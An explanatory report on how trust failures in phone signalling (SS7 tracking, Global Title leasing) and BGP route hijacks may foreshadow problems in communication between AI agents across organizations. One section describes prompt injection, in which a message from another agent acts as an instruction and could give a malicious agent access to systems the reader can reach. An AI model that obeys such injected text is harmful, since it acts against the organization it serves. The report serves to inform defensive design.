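# What telecom and routing trust failures predict for communication between AI agents across organizations

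## What kinds of trust does communication between organizations depend on?

Phone companies, internet providers, banks and airlines all run computers that act on messages from computers they do not control. A phone network in Spain delivers a text because a network in Canada sent it. A router in Brazil changes where it sends traffic because a neighboring network announced a new route. The receiving organization has to decide which messages to believe. For decades, phone and internet operators mostly believed whatever other operators sent, and outsiders exploited that to track phones, divert traffic and fake caller ID. Companies are now connecting their AI agents to agents at other companies, while engineers are still working out how an agent should decide which of the other's messages to trust.

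One definition of trust in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a willingness to act on other parties' assertions in the expectation of a good outcome. But a single message usually carries several assertions, and a receiver can be right to believe only some of them.

### Five questions about one request

A travel site's AI agent helps a customer choose a destination and dates, then contacts the airline's own agent to book the flight. Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) use this case in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols (agreed sets of message formats and rules). Suppose the airline receives a message asking it to book one seat to New York on 3 March for this customer and charge the card on file. Before acting on it, the airline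 may want to know five things: who sent the message, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether the sender is allowed to make this request, on whose behalf the sender is acting, and who is responsible for any harm that results.

Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be, or that a message came from its claimed sender. The airline authenticates the travel site by making the site's server prove that it holds a secret key nobody else should have. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines the term around a person logging in to an account. One definition approved by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, suits software better because it covers any entity that has to show its identity to another. Many systems accept less than proof, often just an API key, which is a long password that one program presents to another. In NIST's *Back to the Future*,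 a 2026 blog post on agent security, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that such a key does not prove identity, since anyone who gets hold of it can use it.

A digital signature lets the recipient detect alteration. The sender computes a code from the message using a private key, which it keeps secret, and anybody can check that code with the matching public key. If someone in between changes 3 March to 13 March, the check fails. The signature also ties the message to whoever holds the private key, so it helps with authentication. NIST notes that a signature does not keep a message confidential or protect against replay. If an eavesdropper resends yesterday's signed booking, the signature still passes the check. To detect the duplicate, the airline needs something extra, such as a number that the site may use only once.

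The airline still has to know that the public key belongs to the travel site. A certificate is a digital document, signed by a certificate authority, that binds a name to a public key. The travel site's certificate ties its web address to the key that checks its signatures. The airline then has to trust the authority that signed it. It may check that authority's key using another authority's certificate, and so on until the chain reaches a trust anchor, an authority whose key the airline accepts without further proof. The certificate authorities whose keys come with a web browser are trust anchors. NIST's glossary entry *trust anchor* defines one as an entity "for which trust is assumed". Cryptography reduces how much the airline has to assume and moves the assumption somewhere easier to guard, but can't eliminate it.

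Keys also leak, so an authority can revoke a credential, which means withdrawing it before it expires. If a thief copies the travel site's private key on Monday and the authority revokes the site's certificate, an airline will refuse the thief's bookings on Tuesday only if it checks for revocations.

A certificate of this kind links a name to a key and establishes very little else. An attestation can cover other facts. It is a signed statement in which one party vouches for a fact about another. For example, a trade body might attest that the travel site is an accredited ticket seller. The value of that attestation depends on how carefully the trade body checked before signing.

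The airline must still decide whether the authenticated party may do what it asks, which is called authorization. For example, the airline might let the travel site look up a customer's trips but not cancel them. Newcomers tend to confuse authentication with authorization, and much of the trouble described in later sections comes from systems that had some authentication but almost no authorization.

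Delegation means giving another party authority to act on one's behalf, as the customer does by telling the travel site's agent to book the flight. The customer is then the principal, the person or organization for whom the agent acts. Rosenberg and Jennings distinguish two arrangements that look alike from outside. In one, the travel site has its own contract with the airline and logs in under a business account that is not specific to any traveler, so the airline has to rely on the site to identify the customer. In the other, the customer has the airline account and grants the site's agent permission to use part of it, so the airline can check which customer is asking.

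A permission that comes directly from the customer can take two forms. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines both in an extension of OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another. Under impersonation, the credential makes the agent indistinguishable from the customer. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential typically names both the agent and the person it represents. The difference matters most after a mistake. If the agent impersonated the customer, the airline's records show that the customer booked the flight, and the customer has little evidence to dispute them. Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which is a crude form of impersonation.

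Contracts, regulators and courts determine who is responsible for harm, and technical measures can only supply them with evidence. In the phone industry, for example, *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2024), a consultation by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a voluntary code for operators that rent out their network addresses to other firms. An operator that follows the code accepts responsibility, including liability, for whatever those firms send. Someone has to accept it because the receiving network sees only the operator's address. The rules for AI agents are less settled. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for records good enough to reconstruct what happened when an agent fails, and to separate what a human intended from what the agent did.

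A receiver can get good answers to the first four questions and still do damage. Rosenberg and Jennings mention an agent that confuses New York with York. If that agent books the ticket, the signature verifies, the site has permission, and the customer did delegate the task, but the ticket is for York instead of New York.

### Why a closed club can do without checks

Operators of the early phone network could answer all five questions without examining any messages. They relied on implicit trust, accepting a message as genuine because it arrived over a connection supposedly open only to members. According to *SS7*, an article by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, engineers developed the phone signalling system of that name in the 1970s for state-owned networks with tight control over access. The line a message arrived on identified its sender, and nobody else was on that line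 to alter it. Every member was a phone company, making requests for a phone company's reasons and on behalf of its own subscribers. If something went wrong, there was a known national operator to complain to.

This was a reasonable system. Checking identity once, when a member joins, takes much less work than checking every message. Members who expect to deal with each other for decades have a lot to lose by cheating, and the others can disconnect any member that does. But all five answers depend on the membership list. Once an outsider obtains a line, or a member starts renting out its own, the receiver can no longer rely on any of them, even though the messages look exactly as they did before.

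Three systems that began this way supply most of the evidence in what follows.

Signalling System No. 7, or SS7, is the set of protocols that 2G and 3G phone networks use to set up calls, deliver texts and keep track of customers roaming abroad. Ofcom describes it as a system for operators "who were assumed to be trustworthy". Operators trusted that a message on the signalling network came from a genuine operator with a proper reason to send it.

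The separate networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. A network that received an announcement trusted that the announcer had a right to those addresses and that the path it described was real. *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Murphy, 2006) says that BGP had no means of checking either, and that authenticating a neighboring network does not help when a legitimate neighbor passes on false information.

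Caller ID shows the number a call supposedly comes from. The receiving phone company trusted the previous company in the call's path to supply the correct number, because people traditionally regarded the phone network as "a closed trusted network" (*Toward Authenticated Caller ID Transmission*). Internet telephony then joined the phone network and gave attackers "new and inexpensive tools" for impersonation (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014, *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements*).

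### AI agents, and how they differ from tools

An AI agent here means software in which a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, decides what to do next on behalf of a principal. According to Rosenberg and Jennings, developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it instructions, background documents and descriptions of the tools it can use, along with what the user has typed. The model then chooses whether to ask the user for more information, look something up, or take an action such as booking a flight. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) emphasize that agents act autonomously, pursuing complex goals with limited human supervision.

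A conventional booking system that receives an odd sentence in the passenger-name field stores or rejects it, but a language model may follow it. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text that reaches a model as information but acts as an instruction. Rosenberg and Jennings conclude that one agent needs a high level of trust in another before the two communicate at all, because a malicious agent could use prompt injection to gain access to any system the other can reach. Even an unaltered message from a properly authenticated sender can subvert the agent that reads it, a problem that phone exchanges never had in quite this form.

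Agents communicate outward in two main ways, each with its own leading protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, Google and its partners launched A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, now houses it.

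A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the difference with a car repair shop staffed by AI agents. The mechanic agent uses MCP to read error codes from a diagnostic scanner and look up a procedure in the repair manual. When it needs a part, it uses A2A to ask the supplier's agent whether the part is in stock, which may lead to a longer exchange and an order. The scanner has fixed inputs and outputs and behaves predictably. The supplier's agent reasons and plans, and may do something nobody at the repair shop expected. It is also opaque, meaning that the repair shop can't see its tools, memory, model or plans. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, treats this opacity as the whole difference between the two protocols. The shop sees only a public description of the agent and the progress of the task, and has to take the rest on trust.

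Both A2A and MCP can be used within one organization or between organizations. In the same example, the shop's manager agent and its mechanic agent work for one business, while a tool that an agent reaches through MCP may well belong to someone else. The A2A Project also says that an agent might offer some of its simpler skills as MCP tools. The comparison with phone and routing networks applies when a message crosses from one organization to another, whichever protocol carries it.

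### The question, and how far three cases can answer it

When a protocol between organizations starts with optional or missing authentication, what tends to follow, and do AI agents fit the pattern?

There is some reason to think they might. Fisher and Galluzzo write that early agent deployments are "repeating a familiar pattern", with features and quick returns ahead of security. Official guidance in the United States has started with the easier half of the problem. Booth and colleagues confine their first effort to agents inside an enterprise, where the owner has more control, and put off external agents from untrusted sources. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still soliciting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity center, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the page's new term for AI.)

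There is also reason to doubt the comparison with SS7, because the designers of agent protocols can draw on ready-made identity standards that SS7's designers lacked. MCP, for example, already relies on OAuth for authorization, as Booth and colleagues note. But it is unclear how many developers will enable these protections.

We cannot estimate how often protocols that begin without authentication fail from SS7, BGP and caller ID alone. Three cases are too few, and these are well known because they went wrong, while a protocol that never attracted an attacker would have left little to study. They are also not fully independent, since SS7 and caller ID grew up in the same phone network. But they are documented well enough to show how the failures happened, including who gained access, why the members did not shut them out, and who would have had to pay for the fix. We can reasonably expect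 a similar course of events where the same conditions hold for AI agents, and with less confidence where they do not.

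## How did outsiders come to send messages as trusted phone companies?

When a customer of a Spanish operator lands in Toronto and switches on her phone, the Canadian network needs authorization from the Spanish one to serve her. The Spanish network then records where she is so that it can forward her calls and texts. The networks exchange these messages over SS7. Each message carries a return address called a Global Title, which looks like an ordinary mobile number but identifies a piece of an operator's equipment. The sending equipment fills in the title itself, and carriers in between pass the message along, but nothing in the message proves that the title belongs to the sender. *Bad Connection* (April 2026), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explains that SS7 also cannot detect alterations or hide a message's contents.

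The Spanish operator has just as little information for deciding whether to answer the sender. Foreign networks have ordinary reasons to ask where a subscriber is, since they must locate a phone to deliver a text to it, but a stranger can use the same request to track her. While the network was closed to outsiders, operators could set their equipment to answer such requests.

Engineers have long known that SS7 is insecure and have mostly given up on repairing SS7 itself. In 2019, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote, in a passage quoted by Ofcom, that SS7 "has no real security built in" and that expecting the standard to change was impractical.

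### More members, same rule

Starting in the 1980s, governments sold off their phone monopolies and licensed competitors, and most of the European Union opened phone service to competition in 1998. Every new mobile operator needed a connection to the signalling network, because its customers expected to call people on other networks and use their phones while travelling. According to Citizen Lab, over a thousand operators now belong to the network.

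Other kinds of company also joined the signalling network. Roaming hubs connect an operator to many foreign networks at once, so it doesn't have to negotiate with each of them. Messaging firms send appointment reminders and login codes in bulk. Virtual operators sell mobile service over another company's masts, and lookup services tell businesses whether a number is valid and which network it is on. Many of these firms connect to the international carriers and send signalling queries on behalf of their customers, which, according to Citizen Lab, gives those customers an indirect channel into the signalling network.

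Outsiders didn't have to break in, because companies provided each new connection for a commercial purpose and earned money from it. But receiving operators kept trusting messages on the grounds that only phone companies could send them, even after that had stopped being true.

Global Title leasing took this furthest. An operator rents one or more of its Global Titles to another company, which can then exchange messages with mobile networks around the world. The messages appear to those networks to come from the operator. Some lessees have sent their traffic through the operator's network, where the operator could inspect it. Others have connected through a separate carrier, so the operator could not directly see what they sent under its name. Lessees can also sublease Global Titles to other companies. Ofcom asked the operators that hold mobile numbers beginning +44, the UK country code,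 about their leases and counted 85 arrangements between eight operators and 75 lessees.

The tenant rents the operator's reputation. A network that distrusts an unknown tracking firm will still answer a British mobile operator, and Ofcom found that tenants with bad intentions valued +44 titles because other networks presumed them safe. Requiring operators to digitally sign SS7 messages would not have prevented this on its own, because a landlord could have signed its tenant's messages and they would have passed the check.

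### What outsiders did with the access

In 2008 the German security researcher Tobias Engel showed at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Berlin, that someone with SS7 access could find a phone's rough location from its number. In 2014 Engel and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl, gave separate talks at the same conference, demonstrating more precise tracking and the interception of calls and texts.

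Criminals used the weakness against German bank customers in January 2017. They already had the victims' online banking logins, and they used SS7 to divert text messages containing the banks' one-time codes for approving transfers. The operator O2-Telefónica confirmed the diversions to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which reported them that May. The banks had no part in running SS7, but by authenticating customers through text messages, they took on a risk that they could not see or fix.

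Surveillance firms seem to have been the steadier users. Ofcom recounts reporting by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Rayzone, an Israeli intelligence company, leased Global Titles from two operators in the Channel Islands, and that somebody used such titles in attempts to locate Princess Latifa of Dubai as she tried to escape her father. A 2023 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports linked leased titles to the extraction of location data from the phone of a journalist in Mexico, who was murdered the next day. These accounts rest on leaked documents, invoices and samples of traffic, which show that leased titles were used for surveillance but not how often.

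*Bad Connection* is the most detailed public account so far. Its main evidence is a set of logs from signalling firewalls, the filters that some operators place between their own network and other networks. Cellusys, which sells such firewalls, supplied the logs. The signalling carrier Telenor Linx, the data firm Roaming Audit and the security firm P1 Security also worked on the analysis. Citizen Lab compared the logs with operators' filings about their addresses and carriers, internet routing and domain records, and regulators' registers of who holds which numbers.

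The researchers first looked for bursts of location requests about one subscriber that came from several operators' addresses within minutes. They then looked for oddities in how the messages were built. When messages from supposedly unrelated networks on different continents shared the same oddities, a single system had probably produced them all. The researchers found two groups, which they call STA1 and STA2, for "surveillance threat actor", and searched older logs for the same addresses and oddities to see how long each had been active.

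On 25 November 2024 STA1 tried to locate a customer of a Middle Eastern operator, a well-known company executive whom the operator classed as a "VVIP". Over about four hours it sent requests under the identities of eleven operators in nine countries. When requests over SS7 failed, it switched to Diameter, the newer signalling protocol of 4G networks, and then back. Older logs contain more than 500 attempts, dating back to November 2022, that Citizen Lab attributes to the same group. They targeted subscribers of networks in Thailand, South Africa, Norway, Bangladesh and other countries.

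STA2 targeted the phone as well as the network. On 11 February 2025, after an initial location request, it sent its target a hidden text instructing the SIM card to report the phone's location. The firewall blocked the text, and STA2 moved on to Diameter. Citizen Lab traces this group back to October 2022 and attributes more than 15,700 location attempts to it, although the yearly figures in the same report add up to 14,171. One of the group's addresses is in a range that the Swedish regulator allocated to a company called Telenabler. Citizen Lab had already named that address as a frequent source of tracking in a 2023 report. Over 1,700 more attacks came from it between October 2023 and April 2025, so public exposure evidently did not get it disconnected.

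These counts cover only attempts that reached a firewall, so they are weak evidence of how often similar requests succeed against networks without one, where nobody would have logged them.

Citizen Lab doesn't name any company or government as directly responsible. It thinks STA1 was probably a commercial surveillance vendor's system with several government clients. If so, "STA1" refers to one set of tools and possibly many different customers. It finds "clear links" between STA2 and Fink Telecom Services, a Swiss firm that journalists had earlier connected to phone tracking. The links are shared naming patterns and attacks on the same days, and Citizen Lab concedes that it can't rule out spoofing. This difficulty comes from the design of SS7. Its messages don't prove who sent them, so an investigator reading one years later is no better able to identify the sender than the network that received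 it.

Citizen Lab identifies three networks as repeated entry points: 019Mobile in Israel, Tango Networks UK, and Airtel Jersey, now part of the Sure group. It stresses that an operator's address on an attack does not necessarily mean that the operator took part, since the sender may have leased the address, gone through an intermediary or forged it. It doesn't believe that 019Mobile conducted the attacks. Only 019Mobile replied to Citizen Lab's questions before publication, and Citizen Lab wrote that the company's assertions did not alter its conclusions.

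### Why the newer protocol did not end the problem

Both groups used Diameter, whose designers knew about the weaknesses of SS7. The protocol supports encryption and lets operators' networks authenticate each other. Citizen Lab reports that operators have largely failed to implement these protections and still trust each other much as they did under SS7. As a result, 4G networks remain open to many of the tracking methods that worked on 3G.

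Operators were already buying new equipment for 4G, which made it a natural time to adopt a replacement signalling protocol with security in its specification. They bought the equipment but left the security off. For anyone designing a protocol today, this is probably the most useful fact in the history of phone signalling. An optional protection does nothing until both ends of a connection turn it on, and an operator that insisted on it would have lost contact with partners that hadn't. Few operators wanted to go first because of who pays and who benefits, which is covered in a later section.

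Turning the protections on would also have solved only part of the problem. The encryption that Diameter supports secures one connection at a time, but a message between two distant operators usually crosses the networks of one or more international carriers. Authentication on the last connection proves which carrier handed the message over, but not who wrote it. BGP has the same gap, since a genuine neighbor can pass on false information. To close it, operators would need protection that runs from the original sender to the final recipient. GSMA guidance describes such a scheme for Diameter.

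Operators and carriers have also neglected simpler checks. Operators file details of their networks with the GSMA, and a recipient can compare an arriving message with the supposed sender's filing. According to Citizen Lab, operators seldom enforce such checks. In one of STA1's attempts, an international carrier forwarded a message that named a Thai operator as its source in one place and a Chinese operator in another, a mismatch that can be detected without cryptography.

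The old system, SS7, is still running, and 4G phones commonly register with the 2G or 3G network too so that they keep working where 4G coverage runs out. Ofcom points out that SS7 can therefore reveal the location of somebody who isn't using a 2G or 3G service. An attacker who can reach both the old and new systems can also try one after the other, as STA1 did. This helps the attacker most where an operator's defenses treat the two systems separately.

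Operators will be slow to retire SS7. UK operators have told the government they will stop offering 2G and 3G by 2033 at the latest, and some have already closed their 3G networks. But they will still need SS7 after that, because their customers will travel to countries where the old networks are still in use. No operator can drop SS7 completely until its roaming partners are ready to do the same.

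### What a firewall can and cannot judge

Operators had no way to authenticate senders, so they turned to filtering. After researchers and journalists publicized SS7 tracking and the GSMA issued guidance, operators began to install firewalls for SS7 and later for Diameter. A firewall can reject kinds of request that no foreign network has a legitimate reason to send. It can also flag suspicious patterns, such as several operators suddenly asking about the same person. The firewalls in Citizen Lab's logs blocked many of the attempts described above, including STA2's hidden text.

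However, operators cannot block some requests that reveal a phone's location, because legitimate services depend on them, as Ofcom notes. A firewall cannot distinguish a request that a partner network sends to deliver a text from an identical one that the partner's tenant sends to follow somebody, because both appear to come from the partner. Attackers make filtering harder by spreading their requests over many identities. Citizen Lab cites industry surveys that found that operators were slow to deploy firewalls and had limited protection against attacks that combine the old and new protocols.

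Operators have reason to be careful about what they block. SS7 still has a critical role in international roaming, text messaging and emergency services, and a wrongly rejected message can leave a customer abroad without service or without the code she needs to log in to her bank. If an operator blocks too much, customers will complain the same day, but a customer who is secretly located will probably never find out. Roaming also brings in money, and in Citizen Lab's view the industry has put efficiency, availability and revenue ahead of security.

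UK policy has nonetheless moved away from the old assumption that signalling from other networks can be trusted. In its security code, the government tells larger telecoms providers to treat incoming signalling as untrusted and to validate it, with measures phased in between March 2024 and March 2028. This protects customers of British networks from attacks from abroad, but does much less to stop attacks sent abroad in the names of British phone companies, which Ofcom became responsible for tackling.

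### Banning the lease

The industry first tried a voluntary remedy. In March 2023 the GSMA strongly recommended that its members stop leasing Global Titles, and it published a code of conduct for those that continued. Under the code, landlords were to accept responsibility for their tenants' traffic, vet the tenants, route the traffic through their own networks and limit it to what the declared service needed. Two years later, Ofcom reported that no operator that leased out titles had publicly signed up to the code, and that none of the landlords it questioned had fully implemented it.

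Ofcom also had evidence that good conduct might not be enough. It commissioned a report from Enea, another firewall company, covering traffic from January 2020 to February 2024. Enea associated thousands of +44 titles with malicious signalling, and ranked +44 sixth in the world on a score that accounts for threat severity. No other G7 country was in the top ten. The four largest landlords all appeared in Enea's findings, including the one with the most thorough vetting and technical controls.

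Ofcom traced the 64 titles and groups of titles that Enea gave as examples and found that leasing did not account for all of them. About 40% came from operators known to lease. About 30% belonged to four UK operators that had told Ofcom they did not lease, so they were either generating the traffic themselves or leasing titles after all. About a quarter used numbers that Ofcom had withdrawn, for instance because the operator had gone out of business, but other networks were still accepting messages from them.

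In April 2025 Ofcom banned operators from leasing Global Titles to third parties. It also banned companies from creating Global Titles from numbers they had received secondhand from another operator. Ofcom called leasing a market failure because the operator collects the rent while the harm usually falls on other networks and their customers.

Ofcom had to consider the many legitimate businesses that used leased titles. Virtual operators used them to serve their subscribers, and makers of connected devices used them to keep vehicles and meters online. Bulk texting firms, fraud-prevention services that check whether somebody has recently moved a number to a new SIM card, and security testers hired by the operators also relied on them. Ofcom concluded that these businesses had workable alternatives but needed time to switch. It banned new leases immediately and required existing ones to end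 by 22 April 2026. It gave two kinds of migration until 22 October 2026 because they involved harder technical changes and it had no evidence of misuse. The trade site Commsrisk identifies these as migrations by virtual operators and by services for connected devices.

Ofcom's ban does not cover all +44 numbers. Jersey and Guernsey share the country code but have their own regulators, and Ofcom cannot bind the companies they license. A foreign operator that trusts +44 numbers has little reason to know that some fall outside the ban.

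Jersey followed in December 2025, when its competition regulator, the JCRA, decided to amend every telecoms license (*Case T-076*, 2025). One operator had objected to the timetable and questioned whether the alternatives were feasible, but it withdrew its objections after the JCRA postponed the deadlines. The new conditions still let an operator share global titles with its parent company or subsidiaries, and with suppliers that use them only to serve that operator.

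Guernsey's regulator, the GCRA, proposed a ban on leasing global titles in July 2026, partly because it feared that tenants leaving Britain would move to the island (*Global Title Leasing*, 2026). During 2026 Ofcom had alerted it to at least 28 recent cases of suspicious signalling from titles linked to Guernsey. JT, which says it does not lease titles from its Guernsey numbers, supported a ban. Another phone company, Sure, agreed that misuse causes serious harm but called a ban disproportionate and warned of lost revenue and investment. It preferred to make the GSMA's code binding, with stricter vetting and monitoring. The GCRA replied that such controls would reduce the risk but not adequately address it. Ofcom's finding about the best-run landlord supports the GCRA on this point.

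| Jurisdiction | No new leases from | Existing leases end |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 April 2025 | 22 April 2026, or 22 October 2026 for two uses |
| Jersey | 1 March 2026 | 1 May 2027 |
| Guernsey (proposed) | 1 May 2027 | 1 May 2027 |

Regulators outside the British Isles have been slower to act. In March 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on SS7 and Diameter security, including leasing. Sweden's regulator has warned that Global Title use is "often uncontrolled", according to Telecompaper's *Swedish watchdog PTS says use of Global Title address protocol can pose security risks*. Professional Security's *Leasing of Global Titles banned* reports that when Ofcom announced its ban, the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urged other countries to follow. Bans elsewhere matter because STA1 used operator identities from nine countries in about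 four hours, and could have continued with the other eight if one country had banned leasing.

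## Why can a network still claim internet addresses that belong to another?

Phone engineers mostly gave up on repairing SS7, but internet engineers have designed several cryptographic checks for BGP, which started from the same trust between operators. Each check proves one narrow thing about an announcement, and thieves and careless operators have caused trouble through the parts that nobody checked.

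### How an announcement travels

The internet is made up of roughly 80,000 networks called autonomous systems, each with its own number and run separately by an organization such as an internet provider, cloud company or university. Their addresses come in blocks, called prefixes because every address in a block begins with the same digits.

Suppose a university runs network 1 and holds a block of 1,024 addresses. It buys its connection from a local provider, network 2, which buys its own from a large carrier, network 3. A hosting firm, network 4, is another customer of the carrier. The university announces to the provider that it can deliver traffic for its block. The provider adds its network number to the announcement and passes it to the carrier, which adds its own number and passes it to the hosting firm. The hosting firm now has the path 3, 2, 1, so it sends traffic for the university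 to the carrier. Each of the four networks has only its neighbors' announcements to work from, with no map of the internet.

A network that receives two routes to the same block picks one by its own rules, usually based on cost and path length. But blocks can overlap, and when more than one contains the destination, a router always uses the route to the smallest, called the most specific route. The university might use this rule to bring traffic for one campus in over a separate line.

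Now suppose the hosting firm announces 256 of the university's addresses as its own. The carrier has a real route to all 1,024 addresses and a false one to those 256, so it sends traffic for the 256 to the hosting firm, regardless of the length of either path. It also repeats the false claim to its neighbors, which repeat it to theirs, so honest networks do nearly all of the spreading. A network several steps away receives the claim from a carrier it has dealt with for years, and BGP, as Murphy pointed out, has no mechanism against forged data. The university's own announcement continues to circulate and looks normal.

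The carrier could have stopped this at the start. It has a contract with the hosting firm, so it could list the address blocks the firm may announce and reject announcements for any others. If it doesn't, every network beyond it relies on a check that nobody made. A commentary on CircleID, an internet industry site, calls this a problem of "transitive trust".

Engineers call a false claim to addresses a hijack, often even when it is accidental. A route leak is a different fault, which an IETF document by Sriram defines as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope". If the university bought a second connection from another carrier and mistakenly repeated that carrier's routes to its local provider, traffic between two large networks might start passing through the small campus line. Every announcement would name the right holder of the addresses, so proof of who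 holds them would not expose the mistake.

### Three false claims

On 25 April 1997, a router at MAI Network Services, an American internet company, accepted about 23,000 routes from a customer. MAI had no filter on what this customer could send. Bono (1997), writing for the company in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, called this "our error". For reasons he could not explain, the router then split the routes into smaller blocks and erased their paths. This made MAI's network, autonomous system 7007, appear to be the source of addresses all over the internet. The list had grown past 73,000 routes by the time it set off MAI's alarm, and the carrier Sprint had accepted the false routes and passed them on.

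In 1997, a network called MAI claimed addresses that belonged to others, and nobody checked whether it had any right to them. Some internet providers lost contact with nearly all of the US backbone for up to three hours (RISKS Digest, 1997). *An Internet logic brownout* (Bradner, 1997) calls the failure a brownout rather than a collapse because most of the trouble ended within an hour or so, though it lasted up to seven and a half hours in a few places. MAI cut its link to Sprint after 15 minutes and had unplugged all its equipment within 45, but Sprint's routers kept circulating the false routes. Bradner considered this persistence the basic problem.

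Eleven years later, on 24 February 2008, Pakistan set out to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced 256 addresses that lay inside a block of 1,024 belonging to YouTube, and one of its carriers, PCCW Global, passed the announcement to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructed the event from its monitoring data in *YouTube Hijacking* (2008). The false route reached its widest spread within two minutes. YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. It first announced the same 256 addresses, which won back only some of the traffic. Eleven minutes later, it announced the two halves separately. Networks that received these narrower routes used them instead of the false one, but far fewer networks received them.

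PCCW never checked whether its own customer held the addresses in the false route. It withdrew the route two hours and 14 minutes after it first appeared. Karrenberg (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack*, wrote that YouTube had become unreachable from "most, if not all, of the Internet". But according to the case study, its data cannot show how many sites were affected.

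The third case was a theft from users of Celer Bridge, a service for converting between cryptocurrencies that ran partly on addresses belonging to Amazon. On 17 August 2022, a false route to 256 of those addresses appeared through a British hosting company, QuickhostUK, which may itself have been a victim. On and off for the next two and a half hours, the thief could impersonate part of Celer's service and get users to approve contracts that emptied their accounts. Madory (2022), in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*, puts the loss at about $235,000. Kacherginsky (2022), who investigated for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, counted 32 victims. Amazon started announcing the same 256 addresses itself an hour after the last false announcement ended.

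After a similar theft in 2018, Amazon had published signed records of which networks could announce its addresses. The false announcement matched those records because it named one of Amazon's own networks as the origin. Nobody checked the rest of the path, which implied that QuickhostUK was connected to that network and could deliver its traffic.

### Proving who may announce a block

Those signed records belong to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of certificates that bind blocks of addresses to keys. The certificates follow the allocation of addresses. Five regional registries allocate blocks to providers and other organizations, and each acts as a trust anchor. The registry signs a certificate for the provider's block, and the provider can sign one for the part it passed to the university.

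The university can then sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names a block of addresses, the autonomous system that may announce it as the origin, and the smallest piece that system may announce separately. *Pruning the Tree* (Schulmann and Vogel, 2025) explains that RPKI's designers learned from the certificates used on the web, where many programs never check for revocations. RPKI requires the checking software to look for revocations. It also requires a signed list of everything the university has published, so that nobody can delete a record unnoticed.

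A ROA has no effect until other networks use it. Route origin validation (ROV) is the checking. A program called a validator downloads the world's ROAs, verifies the signatures and gives the network's routers a plain list of who may announce what. The routers compare each incoming announcement with that list. Take the hosting firm's announcement that it is the origin of 256 of the university's addresses:

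- If no ROA covers those addresses, the result is "not found". Networks generally accept the route, as they would have done before RPKI.
- If the university has signed a ROA naming only network 1, the result is "invalid".
- If the university has hired the hosting firm to run its websites, and has signed a second ROA naming network 4 for those 256 addresses, the result is "valid".

Each network decides for itself whether to reject an invalid route, rank it below others or accept it anyway. Rejecting carries some risk, because many invalid routes are honest mistakes. The university would create one itself if it announced part of its block when its ROA allowed only the whole. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,838 blocks with invalid announcements on 30 June 2026. For two-thirds of them, the same network was also announcing a larger, acceptable block that contained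 the smaller one, which looks much more like a paperwork error than a theft.

The Celer announcement was valid by these rules. ROV checks only the last number in the path, which the sender of the announcement supplies. Amazon's ROA allowed three of its networks to announce pieces as small as 256 addresses, and the false route fell within those limits. Madory argues that a stricter ROA, matching the large block that Amazon announced, would have made the false route invalid, and the carrier that received it from QuickhostUK rejects invalid routes. The IETF now recommends strict ROAs for this reason. Even with a strict ROA, a network can falsely claim the whole block, although that claim has to compete with the genuine route. Madory stresses that ROV was meant to limit accidents and can't by itself stop a "determined adversary".

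### Proving the path

BGPsec, which the IETF standardized in 2017, covers the rest of the path. Each network signs the announcement, along with the number of the next network, before passing it on. A recipient can verify that the announcement passed through each network listed, in that order. In the example, the hosting firm could not pretend to have received a route from the university, because it would need the university's signature on that handover. Similarly, when AI agents pass a customer's request down a chain, proof of who started the request does not establish who handled it afterwards.

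Almost nobody uses BGPsec. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues call it "essentially undeployed" in an article about their *Survey on Internet routing security* (2026). A single network on the path that doesn't take part removes the signatures, so early adopters gain very little. BGPsec would also have missed the university's leak. The university had actually received those routes and passed them on, so all the signatures would have been genuine.

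Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) requires less. Each network signs a list of its upstream providers, and other networks check whether a path fits the lists. The university's list would contain only network 2, so a path in which the hosting firm carries the university's traffic up to the carrier would fail. Traffic normally climbs from customers to providers, sometimes crosses between two large networks, and then descends to customers. Many leaks also fail the check because they break this pattern. *Comparative Analysis of ASPA Implementations* (Rigler and Claessens, 2026) describes ASPA as a test for "valley-free" paths, which never go down to a customer and back up again.

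A path that passes the ASPA check is plausible, but the check does not prove that the announcement travelled that way. If a network on the path has not signed a list, that step cannot be checked. But a network that signs a list gains some protection even if most others have not, which is not true of BGPsec. Neither system shows where the traffic goes, because a network can pass on a genuine announcement and then send the packets somewhere else.

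### How far the checks have spread

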